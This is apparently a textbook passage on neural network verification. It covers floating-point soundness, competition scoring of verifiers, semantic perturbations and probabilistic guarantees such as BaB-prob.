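Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter when the margin is also tiny, as it is at the end of a search for the largest safe change to an image. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this to find images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified the network as robust on the regions containing them. The verifier had modeled the network using real-number arithmetic, but the network ran in floating-point arithmetic.

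The result of rounding also depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors can add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples produced different outputs on different hardware, so an input could violate the property on the machine that ran the verifier but not on the organisers' machine. They therefore published two sets of scores, one requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and the other allowing a tolerance of 0.000001.

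| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported, strict | Incorrect or unsupported, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts rise because the tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of them can refute another tool's "proved" verdict. CORA's count rises by 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12, matching the number of false proofs each had reported on SoundnessBench.

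The two sets differ most for NNV on a benchmark of 200 image problems. NNV reported 190 properties as proved, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, which is 19 more than the number of problems, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 of them. Under the strict rule both earned full points, and NNV had the best score on the benchmark. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and its score fell to zero.

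A tolerance can also make a true property appear false. On the full square of the running example, "y is at most 2" is true, but the input (1, 1) gives exactly 2. With any tolerance, this input counts as a violation, although the proof is correct.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 to avoid this. The input must now lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run every counterexample with the same fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool for answering "proved". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

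### Rounding outwards

A verifier's calculations also contain rounding errors. The verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimals, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334], and adding three of these gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the true sum, 1.

In the example with the large constant, outward rounding puts x + 100,000,000 between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so f(x) lies in [0, 8]. This interval contains both the ideal output and the 0 that the computer produces. The verifier can no longer prove that f(x) is at least 0.25, so it returns "unknown".

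The method slows the verifier because it has to calculate the two ends of each interval with different rounding. The fast matrix routines on graphics processors normally round to the nearest representable number, so a verifier that uses them can widen each result by the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, that error is about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values. With 64-bit numbers it is hundreds of millions of times smaller, but the calculation is slower on most graphics processors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, but in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors.

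Even with outward rounding, the bounds may cover only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. To cover the network that actually runs, the verifier must also include its rounding errors at every layer, for every order of addition the hardware might use. If an engineer later rounds the weights to fewer digits, the resulting network needs a new proof.

### What a local property leaves out

Even a correct proof about the right network covers only the inputs in its region. A new photograph of the same object will almost certainly fall outside the region around the old one. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how often a proof would succeed on similar new images, but proves nothing about those images.

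A system could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This takes time, and a "verified" verdict proves only that small changes to the image won't alter the network's label. If that label is wrong, the proof shows that the network makes the same mistake throughout the box.

The box also has the wrong shape for many realistic changes. When a camera moves along a line, the images it records form a curve, because they vary only with the camera's position. The indoor-camera benchmark in the competition replaces this curve with a box, in which each of 5,376 colour values varies independently between its lowest and highest value on the curve. The box contains the real images, but also many in which each pixel appears to come from a different camera position, so a counterexample may be an image the camera could never record.

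### Semantic perturbations

We can describe a realistic change by adding layers in front of the network. To test changes in brightness, for instance, we can add the same number b to every pixel and let only b vary. This is an affine layer with one input, so the verifier handles it exactly and can split the range of b as easily as it splits an input range in ACAS Xu.

A generative model, a network that produces images, can make changes to an image that have no simple formula. In one competition benchmark, the model takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far the digit slants, then passes the slanted digit to a classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one and varies only the control numbers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 problems, proving 65 and finding counterexamples for the other seven.

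Another benchmark uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A generative model produces the images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, which had only these four inputs.

These proofs cover only images that the generative model can produce, so they don't cover rain or a parked vehicle if the model can't generate them. The verifier also has to bound the generative model itself, which may have activation functions that are harder to enclose than ReLUs.

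### Properties of the whole input space

Some properties apply to every permitted input, like the certificates for control systems that cover all states. Others compare two inputs. In the running example, increasing x1 while x2 stays the same never lowers y. To verify this for the whole square, we can take two copies of the network, give both the same x2 and the second an equal or larger x1, and check whether the second output is ever lower.

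Bounding the copies separately doesn't work. Linear bounds place each output in [0, 3], so they only show that the difference lies between −3 and 3. The verifier has to track how matching neurons in the two copies are related, which PyRAT does with zonotopes that share noise terms between the copies. Each comparison also doubles the number of neurons, and a region that covers the whole input space leaves many of them unstable.

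It can also be hard to find a global property worth proving. For a system that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, engineers can require that more wear never increases the predicted lifetime. But nobody can write down a formula for all images of a cat. Robustness can't be required at every input either, because any classifier that outputs more than one label has a boundary where the label changes, and a tiny change to an input near that boundary can alter its label. A global robustness property therefore has to exclude inputs near the boundary, for instance those where the network's margin is small.

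### Probabilistic guarantees

A weaker claim is that the property holds for most inputs, for example with a probability of at least 99.9%. This requires a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs.

The simplest method is to test random inputs. If 6,905 independent samples all satisfy the property, we can be 99.9% confident that it fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. This works for any network, but showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion takes about 7 billion samples.

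*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses branch and bound instead. For each case, linear bounds on the network identify the inputs for which the property certainly holds and those for which it might hold. The probabilities of these two sets are lower and upper bounds for that case, and their sums over all cases bound the overall probability that the property holds. The method then splits a neuron in the case with the largest gap between its bounds.

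Suppose every input in the square of the running example is equally likely. The property "y is at most 1.5" is false, but we can calculate how often it holds:

| Splits so far | Probability is at least | Probability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 87.5% |
| z1 | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| z1, then z2 where z1 ≥ 0 | 81.25% | 85.9% |
| z1, then z2 in both halves | 85.9% | 85.9% |

In the first row, the linear bounds are 2x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. They guarantee that the property holds where x1 is at most −0.5, which is a quarter of the square, and fails where x1 is above 0.75, which is an eighth of the square. If we need a probability of at least 80%, the method can stop at the third row.

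BaB-prob chooses a neuron by estimating how likely a random input is to fall where the linear bounds leave the neuron's sign undecided. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and report that it outperforms earlier probabilistic methods on networks with a medium or large number of inputs.

The proof of soundness assumes that the probabilities are exact. Exact probabilities are easiest to compute when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the method may have to estimate them from random samples, which brings back the statistical uncertainty. The true distribution of inputs is also rarely known, and it can change after deployment.

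A network that satisfies its property with high probability can still fail often. A controller that runs ten times a second and violates its property on 0.1% of readings fails every 100 seconds on average. The guarantee is also of little use against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

NNV's 2025 and 2026 competition entries include a probabilistic method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to calculate a range that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. A "proved" verdict from NNV may therefore mean only that a violation is unlikely.
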